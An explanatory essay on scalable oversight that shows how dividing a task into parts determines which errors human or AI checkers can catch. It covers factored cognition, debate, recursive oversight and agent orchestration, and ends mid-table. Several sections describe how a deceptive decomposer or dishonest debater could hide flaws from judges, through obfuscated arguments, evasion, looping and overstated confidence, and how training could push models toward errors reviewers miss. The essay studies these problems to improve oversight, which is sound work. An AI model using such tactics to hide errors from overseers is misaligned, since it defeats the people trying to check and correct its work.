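# How the way a task is divided determines what human overseers can see

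## What dividing a task does to what an overseer can check

People who give AI systems large tasks usually check only parts of the result, such as the summary of one chapter, a step in a proof, or the few lines that one software agent sends back to another. Scalable oversight is research on how to do this well, and it aims to let people judge AI work that they could not judge unaided. Most of its methods divide the work at some stage, and where they divide it determines which mistakes a checker can see.

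Suppose an AI system has prepared an invented company's accounts, which show 500,000 in spending for the year, 300,000 by department A and 200,000 by department B. One invoice of 40,000 is in both ledgers, so the true total is 460,000. One checker matches every entry for department A to an invoice and confirms the 300,000, and a second does the same for department B and confirms the 200,000. Both have worked properly, and both sign. If the same entries are instead sorted by supplier and divided between the same two people, whoever gets the supplier of the 40,000 invoice will find its number entered twice. That checker finds the error because of how the entries were divided, without being any more careful than before. Repeating the check by department, even ten times, would not reveal the double entry.

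Overseers can also miss defects by putting their effort into the wrong checks. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) studied 36 people overseeing AI agents that wrote code. The participants tested the code and looked at its results, but they left out the one check that could have revealed a hidden defect. Their confidence stayed about the same across tasks, although their success at finding defects varied considerably.

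The *overseer* is the person, or the system standing in for a person, that must decide whether the AI's work is acceptable. A *decomposition* divides a task or claim into *parts* and includes a rule for combining the answers. A part is a *subtask* if it is work to do ("add up department A's invoices") and a *subclaim* if it is a statement to judge ("department A's invoices add up to 300,000"). The *decomposer* draws up the parts, and may be a person, a model or someone with a stake in the result. The rule for combining the answers is the *aggregator*. In the invoice case the aggregator is "all must be true", so the overseer accepts the 500,000 if both departments' invoices add up as stated. Another aggregator might require only that a majority of the parts be true. *Context* is the information a person or model can see while working on a part. The first checker's context included all of department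 A's ledger and none of department B's.

The parts of a task can themselves be divided. If each department is split into offices and each office into single entries, the result is a *decomposition tree*. Its *depth* is the number of divisions from top to bottom, three in this case, and its *leaves* are the parts small enough to judge directly, such as one entry against one invoice. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) sketches a less regular tree for choosing between two designs for a city's public transport. The question splits into usefulness, total cost and a search for risks. Part of judging usefulness is forecasting capacity and use, which requires someone to measure present ridership and extrapolate. These answers can't be combined by adding them up. Somebody has to decide how to weigh a faster route against a more expensive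 one, so the aggregator contains value judgments.

### Why overseers divide work at all

Some AI output is too much for anyone to read carefully. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an internal model, on 372 problems in geometry, computer science, algebra and other subjects. No single referee could cover that range. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), the company withdrew three of them the next day because a sign error invalidated an argument in one and the construction that the other two used. A referee of one of those two papers who assumed the construction was correct could have checked every other line and found no error.

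Other tasks are hard to oversee more because of their kind than their size. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) mentions machine code, corporate networks and the release of a new gene into an ecosystem, where the consequences arrive long after anyone has to approve the plan. In such cases, waiting for results is a poor substitute for judgment. Christiano and colleagues make the same point about transport, where each new piece of evidence on a system's long-term health takes ten years to come in.

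The parts of a divided task are often easier to judge than the whole. Matching an entry to an invoice, for example, takes no knowledge of the company. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, says that dividing helps as long as people find each subtask easier to judge correctly than the main task. Bowkis and colleagues worry about AI safety research, where one of the parts may be a question like "how relevant is this experiment on a purpose-built test model to the model we want to release?" Experts disagree about such questions however small the piece. The paper calls it an open question how far the condition holds in this research, and *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) leaves open, for oversight generally, which tasks can be usefully divided.

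### Four ways of dividing

*Factored cognition* means breaking thinking into many small, mostly independent tasks, each done by a worker who does not know the big picture. *Factored Cognition*, a project page by the research organisation Ought, explains the idea with a thought experiment. A person has fifteen minutes to answer a question, with help from a hundred assistants who are fast copies of that person and have fifteen minutes each. Each assistant then gets a hundred assistants of their own. That makes 10,100 helpers and about 2,500 hours of thinking, done in stretches of at most fifteen minutes. Whoever divides a question also combines the answers that come back, and each worker sees little beyond their own small question.

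Christiano and colleagues turned the idea into a training method called iterated amplification. A person picks subquestions, copies of the current model answer them, and the person combines the answers. The model then learns to produce the combined answer by itself. The person doesn't need to read all of a hundred-page design document, for example, only the fragments that a subquestion calls for. In the experiments, a hand-written program took the person's place on five toy tasks, such as finding the shortest path through a network. The method worked on these tasks, but Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that this gives no evidence about whether people can divide interesting real-world problems.

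In *debate*, two AI systems argue and a judge rules. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) uses counting prime numbers as an example. Suppose the range runs up to 2<sup>20</sup>, a little over a million, and the judge cannot go through it number by number. Alice, one debater, states the number of primes in the whole range and in its lower half; subtraction gives the number in the upper half. If her total is false, the count for at least one half is also false, and Bob, her opponent, points to that half. Alice divides it, Bob points again, and after twenty rounds a single number remains, which the judge tests for primality. Of the whole tree of divisions, the judge sees only the path Bob chose and the number at its end. Nobody combines results for the other numbers, because the verdict on this one settles the debate.

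Beth Barnes, who ran debate experiments with human players, explained on the podcast AXRP why checking a single path can be enough. If an opponent who plays well looks for a flawed leaf and can lead the judge only to a sound one, that is evidence that the whole tree is sound. The judge may be a human or a weaker model. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) found that in most settings the weaker models did not gain as humans did, and in some they became less accurate. The primes example is also a favorable case, because a false total guarantees a false half that Bob can find. Much of the later theory of debate deals with arguments that offer no such guarantee.

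In *recursive oversight*, people use AI to help them judge AI. Leike and colleagues give the example of a system that learns to write fantasy novels. Reading and grading every draft would take the user far too long, so a second system reads the text, summarises the plot, checks the grammar and tracks how the characters develop. The user divides the evaluation into jobs like these, sees mainly the reports rather than the text, and combines them into a judgment that is used to train the system that writes the novels. The user also trained the helper by giving feedback on its simpler job, perhaps with help from a still simpler system. With each added layer, the user does a smaller share of the evaluation, and Leike and colleagues leave open whether small mistakes in the lower layers grow as they pass to the higher ones.

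*Agent orchestration* is already common in commercial software. One AI agent, the *orchestrator*, divides a task, assigns the parts to *subagents* and assembles what they return. *MS-Eval* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026) names Claude Code, Codex and Cursor among the tools that support it. The subagents work in separate contexts and send back short summaries. This separation can be strict. In the system described in *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (2026), a subagent cannot see the orchestrator's conversation and acts only on the instructions, notes and files that the orchestrator attaches. The orchestrator also sees little of the subagents' work. In *SemaClaw* (2026), a design for personal agents, it receives a subagent's result without the reasoning behind it, and *Lost in Delegation* (2026) found cases where a subagent's failure to open a web page never reached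 the orchestrator. A human who reads only the final answer sees just what the orchestrator assembled from the subagents' results.

Orchestration also differs from the other three in its purpose for dividing a task. Ding and colleagues went through 166 workplace tasks and wrote down the best way to delegate each one that needed it. Their two principles were to run as much as possible in parallel and to keep bulky exploratory work out of the main agent's context. These are sensible engineering aims, but they have little to do with whether a person could check the outcome, so a division that meets both very well may still be bad for an overseer.

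### Three places where an error can lie

Some errors lie within a single part of a divided task. If a clerk enters an invoice for 4,000 as 40,000, a checker who has the ledger and the invoice side by side can see the mistake. Dividing the work helps most with errors of this sort, because the checker can give full attention to something small. Bowkis and colleagues call these output-level failures. The sign error was one for a reader of the manuscript that contained it.

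An error can also lie between parts that are each sound, so that it appears only when someone compares them. The double entry is an error of this kind when the task is divided by department. Bowkis and colleagues describe a similar problem in safety research, which they call an aggregation-level failure. Suppose ten papers each give evidence that a new model is not scheming, meaning that it does not covertly pursue a hidden objective. The risk looks low if the ten findings are treated as independent. If they all rest on one shared assumption, the risk may be much higher, even though no single paper contains a mistake. For example, if each test misses a danger half the time, ten independent tests will all miss it about once in a thousand tries, while ten tests with the same blind spot will all miss it half the time.

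The third possibility is an error in the division itself. If the company had a department C that the list of parts left out, both checkers would sign correct totals and the sum would still be wrong. Leike and colleagues insist that a division of an evaluation be exhaustive, since a system in training may push any ungraded aspect in an arbitrary direction. They suggest that one agent propose the division and another criticise it for what it omits. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes errors of division in practice. The lead agent at first gave instructions as brief as "research the semiconductor shortage", and one subagent researched the car industry's chip crisis of 2021 while two others duplicated each other's work on the supply chains of 2025. To fix this, Anthropic had the lead agent give each subagent an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and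 sources, and clear boundaries.

The second and third kinds are not sharply distinct. One could blame the double entry on the division, because a better one would have included the subclaim "no invoice appears in both ledgers". But comparing the two ledgers exposes only the double entry, and to find the omission of department C, someone has to compare the list of parts with the original task. The prime-counting debate avoids both problems because the two halves of a range of numbers share no number and leave none out.

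The way a task is divided determines whether an error falls within one part or between two. Sorting by supplier put both copies of the double entry in the same part, but it would split other errors across parts. Suppose department A pays two firms to clean the same offices. Someone checking the department's bills would see both, while someone checking one supplier at a time would have no reason for suspicion. CeSIA's *Task Decomposition*, a textbook chapter on AI safety, lists independence among the properties of a good decomposition, meaning that each worker should be able to finish a part without relying on the others. Independence makes the work easy to share out, but it also allowed two careful people to approve the same invoice. An overseer with enough time can divide the task in two different ways and check it under each, which takes roughly twice the work.

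### Honest mistakes and deception

In the example so far, the 40,000 went into both ledgers by accident, and the bookkeeper sorted by department out of habit. A bookkeeper who had entered it twice on purpose would also sort by department, but as part of the fraud. Deception here means that the decomposer wants the error missed. When the decomposer is honest, sound parts are fair evidence that the whole is sound, whatever gaps remain, but when the decomposer is deceptive, they may show only that the decomposer knew where the checkers would look.

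AI systems can land between these two cases. Even leaving scheming aside, Bowkis and colleagues expect errors to collect where reviewers are least likely to find them, because training on human approval removes only the mistakes that people notice. The same pressure could plausibly affect how a model divides a task. If people reward the model whenever the parts pass review, it might drift towards parts that pass easily, without anything we would call an intention.

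The four approaches differ greatly in how much they rely on the decomposer's good faith. Factored cognition relies on it heavily. Barnes describes the tree as made of humans who are all trying to give a good answer. Debate assumes much less, since Bob wins by exposing what Alice would like to hide. The critic that Leike and colleagues propose would offer some of the same protection when an evaluation is divided. Orchestration, as companies build it today, mostly assumes good faith. In Anthropic's system, for example, the lead agent that divides the question also decides whether the findings are sufficient.

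## What a checker misses when shown only one part

Whoever divides a task can hide an error more easily when each checker sees very little. In 2019, Ought tested this by having people judge statements about a text while seeing only small parts of it. Some of the statements were false, and an expert had tried to support them.

### A judge who may read 650 characters

Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) describes the first design. A judge must decide what a music reviewer thinks of an album, but may read at most 650 characters of the review, or about a hundred words, which is never the whole text. Two experts who have read the full review each propose an answer. One is honest, and the other tries to get the judge to accept a plausible but wrong answer. The judge may ask them up to six questions. The experts can argue however they like, but they can't invent quotations or misstate where they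 appear in the text, so the judge can rely only on the quotations.

Each question starts a new round. The experts again give competing answers, and a different judge chooses between them in the same way, asking further questions if necessary. The process stops when a judge chooses without asking anything. The rounds form a decomposition tree in which the judges define the parts, and only the experts have read the review.

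Ought could not show that the honest answer reliably won. Players found tactics that suited the game and the music reviews but seemed unlikely to work elsewhere. Even good judges sometimes misread a question, which could let the malicious expert win. The trees also grew very large. In an extreme case, 22 people worked through 195 assignments on 42 subquestions for over two months, and the top question still had no answer. Ought then had the two experts agree on a single path to explore, much as Alice and Bob follow one path in the prime-counting debate. The next experiment used much smaller trees and had several people judge every step.

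### Film reviews, judged one step at a time

In that experiment, which Ought reported in January 2020, an expert read a film review and wrote a claim about it, such as "The film takes a progressive stance on gender relations." The expert had to be at least 90% confident that the claim was right or that it was wrong, and this opinion served as the correct answer. The expert then built a case for the claim, whether it was right or wrong, using subclaims that supported it and quotations that supported each subclaim. A second expert added rebuttals, which also had to be quotations. A rebuttal might show that a supporting passage had a different meaning in context.

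Each judge saw only one step of the argument. Some read a subclaim with the quotations for and against it, and estimated how likely it was to be true. Others read the main claim and its subclaims, and estimated how likely the claim was if all the subclaims were true. At least four people judged each step. Ought accepted a claim only if every step passed, so one wrong judgment could cause a true claim to be rejected.

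Ought compared three versions of each argument. At depth 0, judges saw only the claim and had to guess. At depth 1, they also saw quotations for and against it. At depth 2, subclaims supported the claim and quotations supported the subclaims, so each tree had about four steps. The analysis covered 2,722 judgments and 49 trees, 24 with true claims and 25 with false ones.

| What the argument contained | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
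|---|---|---|---|
| Depth 0: the claim alone | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.55 |
| Depth 1: claim and quotations | 0.82 | 0.36 | 0.65 |
| Depth 2: claim, subclaims and quotations | 0.91 | 0.42 | 0.69 |

Precision is the share of accepted claims that were true, recall is the share of true claims that the procedure accepted, and accuracy is the share of all verdicts that were right. At depth 2, the procedure accepted eleven claims, ten of them true, and rejected fourteen other true claims. Rejecting every claim would have given an accuracy of 0.51.

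These figures are inflated because Ought chose two settings after seeing the data. Judges of the same step disagreed widely, so Ought had to decide whose estimate to count (the lowest, the middle one or something in between) and how high it had to be for the step to pass. It chose both settings separately for each depth, to accept as many true claims as possible while keeping precision above 0.8. At depth 2 the best choice was the 1st percentile, in effect the most sceptical judge's estimate, with a pass mark of 23%.

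The depth-0 row gives an idea of how much such fitting can do by itself. Those judges were at chance, with a median estimate of 50% for both true and false claims. When they had to choose between true and false, they judged 20 of 51 claims correctly. The fitted settings still gave perfect precision, because they accepted only two claims and both happened to be true.

Other settings at depth 2 gave much worse results. With the 25th percentile and a pass mark of 50%, precision fell to 0.60, accuracy to 0.59 and recall to 0.50. With the median judgment and a pass mark of 75%, precision was again 0.60, but recall dropped to 0.25 and accuracy to 0.55. Judges also tended to believe what they read, and on most steps their average estimate was above 50% even for claims that the experts had written to be false. This may be why the most sceptical judge was the most useful.

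Even without a fitted pass mark, the ratings partly separated false claims from true ones. When Ought took the 25th percentile of the judgments on each step, nine of the trees for false claims contained a step rated below 25%, compared with one of the trees for true claims. So people who saw a single step could sometimes tell that it was bad. Ought found no clear difference between depth 1 and depth 2, which adds a layer of subclaims, although some depth-2 judges had more text to read. Also, Ought's own staff wrote the claims, with instructions to pick ones that a depth-2 tree would support well.

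### How false claims got through

Ought studied the nine false claims that got through at the 25th percentile and the 50% pass mark. In eight of the nine trees, judges didn't notice that key evidence was missing. Eight trees, nearly all the same ones, had at least one step that was too complicated. Ambiguous or figurative quotations contributed to the mistake in three. Ought also attributed mistakes to a few claims that were not clearly false and a few badly chosen rebuttals.

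One of the false claims, slightly simplified, was that the reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. It was false because the reviewer was excited about the film's artistic take on history. The subclaims were that the review emphasised the film's political statements about Chinese history, emphasised its criticism of Chinese Communism, described its politically charged reception, and expressed excitement that the film was spreading despite the ban. Each seems to support the claim, but none of them connects the excitement to the politics.

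The second expert could not point this out, because rebuttals had to be quotations and no sentence in the review says "I am not glad about the political statement." To show that something is missing from a text, someone has to have read the whole text and be allowed to report on it.

The judges missed the gap too, which is a little discouraging. The gap lay inside a single step, between subclaims and a claim that were all on the screen, and dividing the work is supposed to help most with errors of that sort. But the judge had to compare four subclaims with the exact wording of a fifth statement, which is a sizable job. Ought's remedy was to simplify the steps, but that requires larger trees, which had already proved hard to finish in 2019.

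AI judges also seem to have trouble noticing what is absent, even when shown a whole solution. In *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (2026), judges read worked solutions with a required computational step deleted and passed 78–99% of them. Passing them is partly defensible, because the judges were asked whether the answer followed, and a reader can sometimes infer the missing step. Still, the largest judge flagged 29.3% of solutions containing an invented fact but only 4.7% of those missing a step.

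### Evidence spread over a whole text

Ambiguous quotations are the hardest problem when the checking of a text is divided. One false claim was that a film "features a group of high-school activists". The supporting quotations called the activists "rich kids angry at their parents" and the film "a movie about slumming brats". Someone who reads only these will probably think of teenagers. The reviewer meant immature people in their twenties, and remarks elsewhere in the review made that clear, including one that a member of the group had graduated from college.

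Ought wrote the difficulty as two probabilities. Let S be the false claim, q the quotation that supports it and t the full text of the review. Then

P(S | q) > 0.6, but P(S | q, t) < 0.1.

A judge who sees only the quotation puts the chance that the claim is true above 60%, while a reader of the whole review puts it below 10%. Both are reasoning properly from what they can see. The second expert's rebuttal has to close that gap, but each judge saw only about 200 characters of rebuttal. Sometimes a 300-character passage would have been enough. In other cases the relevant context was scattered through a review of perhaps 5,000 characters.

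Choosing better quotations doesn't help in the scattered cases, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose ten remarks in different places, equally strong and independent of one another, together lower the claim's probability from 60% to 10%. They reduce the odds from 3 to 2 in favour to 9 to 1 against, a factor of 13.5, so each remark alone reduces them by a factor of about 1.3. A judge who sees the original quotation and any one of the ten remarks will therefore put the claim at about 54%. With a pass mark of 50%, ten judges could each see a different remark and all pass the claim. Cutting the remarks into shorter pieces would only make each of them weaker.

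In this case an aggregator could multiply the ten small effects together and reach the right answer because the remarks are independent, but real remarks seldom are. A college degree counts against "high-school activists" only for someone who knows that the graduate is one of the activists, and that information may be in a different paragraph. A judge who hasn't read that paragraph can't say how much weight the degree should have.

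Ought suggested letting the second expert rebut with claims as well as quotations. A claim such as "the activists are in their twenties" would have its own supporting quotations. This would probably have fixed some of the trees, but Ought had not tried it. The judge would also be relying partly on the experts' claims. Nobody can fake a quotation in this game, but a claim about the whole review may be false, and checking it can require the reading that the division was meant to avoid.

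Scattered evidence also leads judges to reject true claims. In the same settings, judges wrongly rejected twelve claims, and the evidence for six of them was ambiguous or indirect. In one review, the critic's admiration for a film came across in a paragraph about the small humiliations of its heroine, Ruth, though no single sentence revealed much about whether the film was good. Ruth deals with an old racist at the nursing home where she works, and a stranger in a bar spoils the plot of her book.

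Liu and Zhao (2026), in *Memory Is a Derivation*, prove a simple version of this limit. When two passages support a statement only together, a checker that scores each passage separately and uses the highest score will reject the statement if both scores are below the pass mark. Their experiments examine notes that AI agents keep about earlier conversations, with references to the passages each note came from. Those passages were often not enough to support the note, but in about 60% of such cases, more of the earlier conversation did support it.

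The reverse, a false whole made entirely of true parts, also happens and is more worrying for an overseer. In *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025) rearranged the events in 1,303 summaries of books and television episodes so that the new order suggested false causes. In one example, a woman's outing with another man appears to provoke her partner's violence, which actually came first. They tested whether a checker with access to the source would score the accurate summary above the misleading one, on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. A model scored 50.45 when it checked each fact in a summary separately and 64.23 when it read the summary whole.

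The wider view helped, but 64 is still not a good score. Liu and Zhao also got mixed results when they gave AI checkers more of the conversation. The checkers wrongly rejected fewer of the valid notes whose references had been incomplete, but they still accepted well over half of the unsupported notes. For example, a note might say that a user moved to Boston because of a new job when the conversation established the move and the job but not that one led to the other. True and relevant facts seem to make a false connection between them easier to believe. When Liu and Zhao replaced those facts with irrelevant history, the checkers accepted far fewer of the unsupported notes.

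### Taking over unfinished work

A person can have access to all the material and still lack the time to absorb it. In late 2018, Ought ran relay experiments in which programmers took turns on Project Euler puzzles, which require some mathematical insight and a working program. Each person had ten minutes, then left the code and notes to the next, who had not seen any of the earlier work. The 98 people who signed up made 281 attempts at 40 problems, working about 47 hours in total, and solved four of them.

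The longest chain had 41 people. They made real progress, but a mistake in one line of their program was still there when the last of them finished. Although every newcomer could see that line, it was hard to understand a large program well enough in a ten-minute turn to know that the line was wrong. Newcomers to other problems found ten pages of notes and no clear next step, and some spent their whole turn reading.

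The relay worked better when someone left a job that made sense by itself. For example, one problem needed a fast test for whether a number is prime, which a newcomer could write in ten minutes without knowing what it was for. Ought also found it useful to write tests for subproblems, so that later participants did not have to trust earlier code without checking it.

Four solutions out of 40 is a poor result, but it is weaker evidence about dividing work than it might seem. Participants' skill varied a lot, and some could not have solved these problems alone. Only 25 of the problems had five or more attempts. Ought also did not run a proper comparison with people working alone, though its early trials with question trees give some idea of the overhead. Groups took at least one to two hours to answer school exam reading questions that take one person five to ten minutes.

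### Do hard problems come apart?

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, argued in 2022 that anyone who had worked in a company could have predicted the relay's failure. Firms have strong reasons to divide intellectual work well, but Wentworth thinks they mostly do it badly, because problems rarely divide cleanly and people are poor at finding new ways to divide them. For example, when a business owner and a lawyer draw up a contract together, the owner knows what the business needs and the lawyer knows the law, but someone who knew both would usually write a better contract. An engineer who agreed with Wentworth described projects in which the best solution to a problem with a laser was to change an algorithm. A checker who had only the laser's specifications could not see that solution.

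Wentworth accepts that some work divides well, as it does on assembly lines, but argues that a large problem such as AI alignment has to divide well all the way through. If even one subproblem can't be split without losing something crucial, the method fails there, even if the rest divides well. Good intentions don't help much, because the difficulty is getting the right information to the right person.

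One reply is that the experiments were tiny. The film-review trees had about four steps each. Ought expected that trees of depth 5 would reliably settle a larger set of claims, but we don't know whether that is true. Ought ended these experiments at the end of 2019 and turned to building Elicit, a tool for forecasters. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, pointed out that a hundred rounds of iterated amplification with two subquestions each would approximate a tree of 2<sup>100</sup> workers, far larger than any human organisation. Shah added that copies of one model would have less office politics, and that designing an elaborate way for them to work together would take the same effort however many copies used it.

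Wentworth accepted the point about elaborate procedures but not the one about size, because bureaucracies seem to get worse as they grow. Small trees do not seem able to refute factored cognition, but they cannot support it much either. When evidence is scattered, adding workers does not help unless somebody finds intermediate claims that combine it faithfully.

Another reply is that checking a solution may be easy to divide even when finding one is not. This was one of Ought's reasons for moving, in 2019, from dividing tasks to dividing the evaluation of answers, and it used Sudoku as its example. Nobody can fill in one row of a Sudoku without considering the rest of the grid, but 27 people could check a finished grid by each taking one row, column or box. If they all approve and the printed numbers are unchanged, the solution is correct, because any other error would show up within a part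 that somebody checked. Checking the film reviews was much harder to divide, because no set of short passages settles whether a reviewer is being ironic. The Sudoku argument therefore applies only to answers that are correct whenever each small part passes its own check, and much of what overseers have to judge is more like the reviews.

How well a problem divides also depends on what each worker has to report, so some tasks that look indivisible may just need different instructions. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) use the example of finding the second-smallest number in a long list in *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?* Suppose one worker has 3, 5 and 9 and another has 4, 7 and 8. If each reports the second-smallest number in their own half, the answers are 5 and 7, and the correct answer, 4, is lost. If each reports the two smallest, the person who combines the answers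 can find 4 among 3, 5, 4 and 7.

Xu and colleagues also describe tasks for which changing the instructions is not enough. They imagine that every worker gives the best possible report within the permitted format, and that the best available aggregator combines the reports. If the result is still much worse than the correct answer, dividing the task has lost something that better workers cannot recover, which they call the "silo effect". But when one model reads everything at once, its errors can grow faster than the length of the text. When they do, Xu and colleagues show that a divided reading does better beyond some length, provided that the errors on each piece stay within a fixed limit.

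## Arguments divided so that nobody can find the error

A debater who defends a false answer decides how to divide the argument for it, and would prefer a division that makes the error hard to find. The opponent chooses which part the judge sees, but when researchers at OpenAI tried debates between people, they found that the opponent may not know which part to choose. Earlier work on debate had given some reason to think that the opponent's choice would keep the division from mattering much.

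### What perfect debaters could prove to a judge

Irving and colleagues based their hopes for debate on a theorem from complexity theory, the branch of computer science that sorts problems by the time and memory they require. They replaced the human judge with a program that runs in polynomial time, which roughly means that it stays fast as the questions get longer. On its own, the program can settle only what it can quickly work out. If an adviser shows it a proposed solution, it can also settle questions whose solutions are easy to check. With two opposing advisers who take turns, it can settle harder questions with each added round. When the number of rounds can grow with the length of the question, the program can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes.

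In symbols, the judge should find for Alice exactly when

∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1.

Here q is the question, H is the judge's program, x₀ and x₂ are statements by Alice, and x₁ is a statement by Bob. The formula means that Alice has an opening statement that lets her counter any reply from Bob, and so on until the judge rules for her. If her original answer is false, Bob has the winning replies.

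For example, if Alice and Bob disagree about the result of a billion-step computer simulation, they can keep halving it, as they did with the range of numbers in the prime-counting debate. After thirty rounds they disagree about a single step, which the judge can compute. This works if the simulation involves no chance and each of its states is short enough to write down.

In February 2026, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, worked out how little of a debate such a judge needs to read. Alice writes out a whole computation as a series of simple operations, each of which combines two bits into one. Bob points to an operation that he thinks is wrong. The judge reads Bob's pointer and then three bits, namely the result of that operation and its two inputs. For a computation of s operations, this comes to

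log₂(s) + 3 bits.

The judge therefore needs to read 23 bits for a computation of about a million operations, and 43 bits for a trillion operations. Brown-Cohen and colleagues applied this method to the judge's own program and showed that a judge can settle any PSPACE problem by reading a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the input's length. They put this number at around 20 for an input of a million bits. That is the minimum when the answer depends on every bit of the input, and their method may use a few times as many for harder problems, which is still a tiny fraction of the debate.

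The judge can read so little because Bob searches for the error, and both results assume that the debaters have unlimited computing power. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list debaters with limited power as an open problem. In the prime-counting debate, Bob can point to the false half only if he can count the primes in it. That is easy for numbers up to a million, but for numbers up to 2<sup>200</sup>, the best method that Irving and colleagues mention would take roughly 2<sup>100</sup> steps, far more than any computer could run. They present the theorem as an analogy and do not expect real models to solve everything in PSPACE. They hope that in real debates, too, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and say that this needs to be tested by experiment.

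### Tricks in debates between people

Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, in *Writeup*, describe debates that they ran at OpenAI in the second half of 2019. Two people who understood a physics problem argued about it in front of a judge who did not. One defended the correct answer and was honest throughout, while the other defended a clearly worse answer. The judge had at most ten minutes to read the debate, and the team wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time. The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short but tricky problems. For example, an ice cube with a large air bubble in it floats in a glass of water. Does the water level fall, rise or stay the same when the ice melts? (It stays the same, because floating ice displaces its own weight of water and the bubble weighs almost nothing.)

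The first debates had few rules and did not work reliably, even when the judges were bright, motivated and willing to spend about an hour. Dishonest debaters were often evasive. In one debate, the honest side asked whether the water level would stay the same if the ice had frozen unevenly, so that its density varied. The dishonest debater pretended not to understand, asked what "varying" meant and changed the subject by adding a new question. Judges found it hard to keep track of which objections the debaters had answered.

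The team responded with fixed rounds. Each debater made an argument of two to four claims, in no more than 250 characters, and then objected to parts of the other's argument. One disputed objection became the subject of the next round. The judge decided the whole debate on the last round, which concerned something very narrow, so debaters had less to gain from changing the subject.

Fixed rounds are little help against a debater whose claims are all true but create a false impression. Dishonest debaters often did this by setting up the problem wrongly. In the accounts with the double entry, for example, both departments' totals match their invoices, so an honest debater who had to attack one of those totals would lose. In *Debate update*, their report on the later experiments, Barnes and Christiano responded by adding a question to every round, which asks which side has the better answer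 given the questions and answers so far. The honest debater can choose to argue that question and point out that the two totals do not rule out an invoice that appears in both.

Looping was possible because, in one version of the rules, a random draw decided which debater chose the next question. A dishonest debater could return to the same question at every opportunity, so the debate never reached anything the judge could decide. Barnes and Christiano therefore made debaters give up a small part of their score to choose the next question. If neither was willing to, the debate ended, and if both were, a random draw decided between them.

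Dishonest debaters could also gain by overstating their confidence. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true. The honest debater gives this figure, and the dishonest one says 99.99%. If the win goes to whoever gave the truth the higher probability, the dishonest debater wins 98% of the time. Barnes and Christiano instead scored each debater by the logarithm of the probability they gave to the truth. Relative to the honest debater, the dishonest one then gains about 0.02 when the claim is true and loses about 5.3 when it is false, an average loss of nearly 0.09. The team introduced cross-examination to counter another trick, shifting the meaning of a word during the debate.

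These rules mostly help an honest debater who knows what is wrong with the other side's argument. Barnes and Christiano found that a dishonest debater could often get around them with an *obfuscated argument*, in which both sides know the conclusion is false but neither can locate the flawed step.

### No factor below X and none above

Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two primes from a series of numbers published as a factoring challenge. Nobody has publicly found the two primes, but quick tests can show that a number is not prime without finding its factors.

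Two debaters are asked whether RSA-2048 has any prime factors, meaning factors smaller than itself. The honest debater runs one of these tests and gives a proof in two steps that the test can be trusted: a certain lemma is true, and the lemma implies that the test is always right when it finds that a number is not prime. The dishonest debater picks a number X and argues:

1. RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X.
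2. RSA-2048 has no prime factor above X.

One of these claims, taken literally, is always easy to refute, because one of the two primes is smaller than the square root of RSA-2048 and the other is larger. If X is below the square root, the larger prime makes claim 2 false, and if X is above it, the smaller prime makes claim 1 false. The example works if both claims are about the smaller prime alone and this prime is equally likely to be below or above X.

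The honest debater then knows that one claim is false but not which one. Anybody who could always tell which claim was false could factor the number. They could ask which side of X the prime lies on, divide that side in two, ask again, and find the prime after about a thousand answers. Unlike Bob in the prime-counting debate, the honest debater has to guess, and will be disputing a true claim after one wrong guess. The chance of guessing correctly even twenty times in a row is about one in a million.

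The dishonest debater can make the same complaint about the honest proof, that one of its two steps must be wrong but it is hard to know which. Every leaf of the honest argument is true, but so are almost all the leaves of the dishonest one, so a judge who checks only a few will probably see no difference.

Barnes and Christiano doubt that this example would cause trouble in a real debate, because the two arguments are different in kind. The proof that the test works is much easier than factoring, so the honest debater might persuade the judge that someone would have found a flaw in it if there were one. Nobody would expect to find the factors of RSA-2048 just by looking. But this reply has limits, because mathematicians have sometimes believed incorrect proofs for years.

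The example still holds, although the public factoring record has advanced. *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) gives the two prime factors of an 896-bit number in the same series, which Weis factored with Anthropic's model Claude on 19 September. *Is RSA broken?* (2026), a website that tracks these records, estimates that RSA-2048 would be about 35 billion times harder to factor by the same general method. On 2 December the NSA (the American signals intelligence agency) and two other government bodies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use. They did not name the discoveries, and saw no immediate and widespread threat. If someone factors RSA-2048, the example would work just as well with a longer number.

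### A flaw that its own author cannot find

A debater can build an obfuscated argument without relying on a hard problem like factoring. Barnes and Christiano give a general method for a debater who has to defend an answer, whether or not it is true. The debater looks for a related subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50% likely if it is wrong. The subclaim should sound like something an honest person would argue, and be substantial enough to help the case if the judge accepts it. The debater argues that the subclaim is true and that it implies the answer, then defends each of these claims in the same way.

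Suppose a debater has to defend a false claim F, and let A be a statement that neither side can settle, with a 50% chance of being true. The debater claims "A" and "if A, then F". In formal logic, an if-then statement is false only when its first half is true and its second half is false. Since F is false, exactly one of the debater's two claims is false, but the debater doesn't know which. It is the first if A is false and the second if A is true.

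The debater can now divide each claim again, using two more unsettled statements, B and C. "A" becomes the first two rows of this table, and "if A, then F" becomes the last two.

| Leaf | False only when |
|---|---|
| If B, then A | A is false and B is true |
| If (if B, then A), then A | A is false and B is false |
| If C, then (if A, then F) | A is true and C is true |
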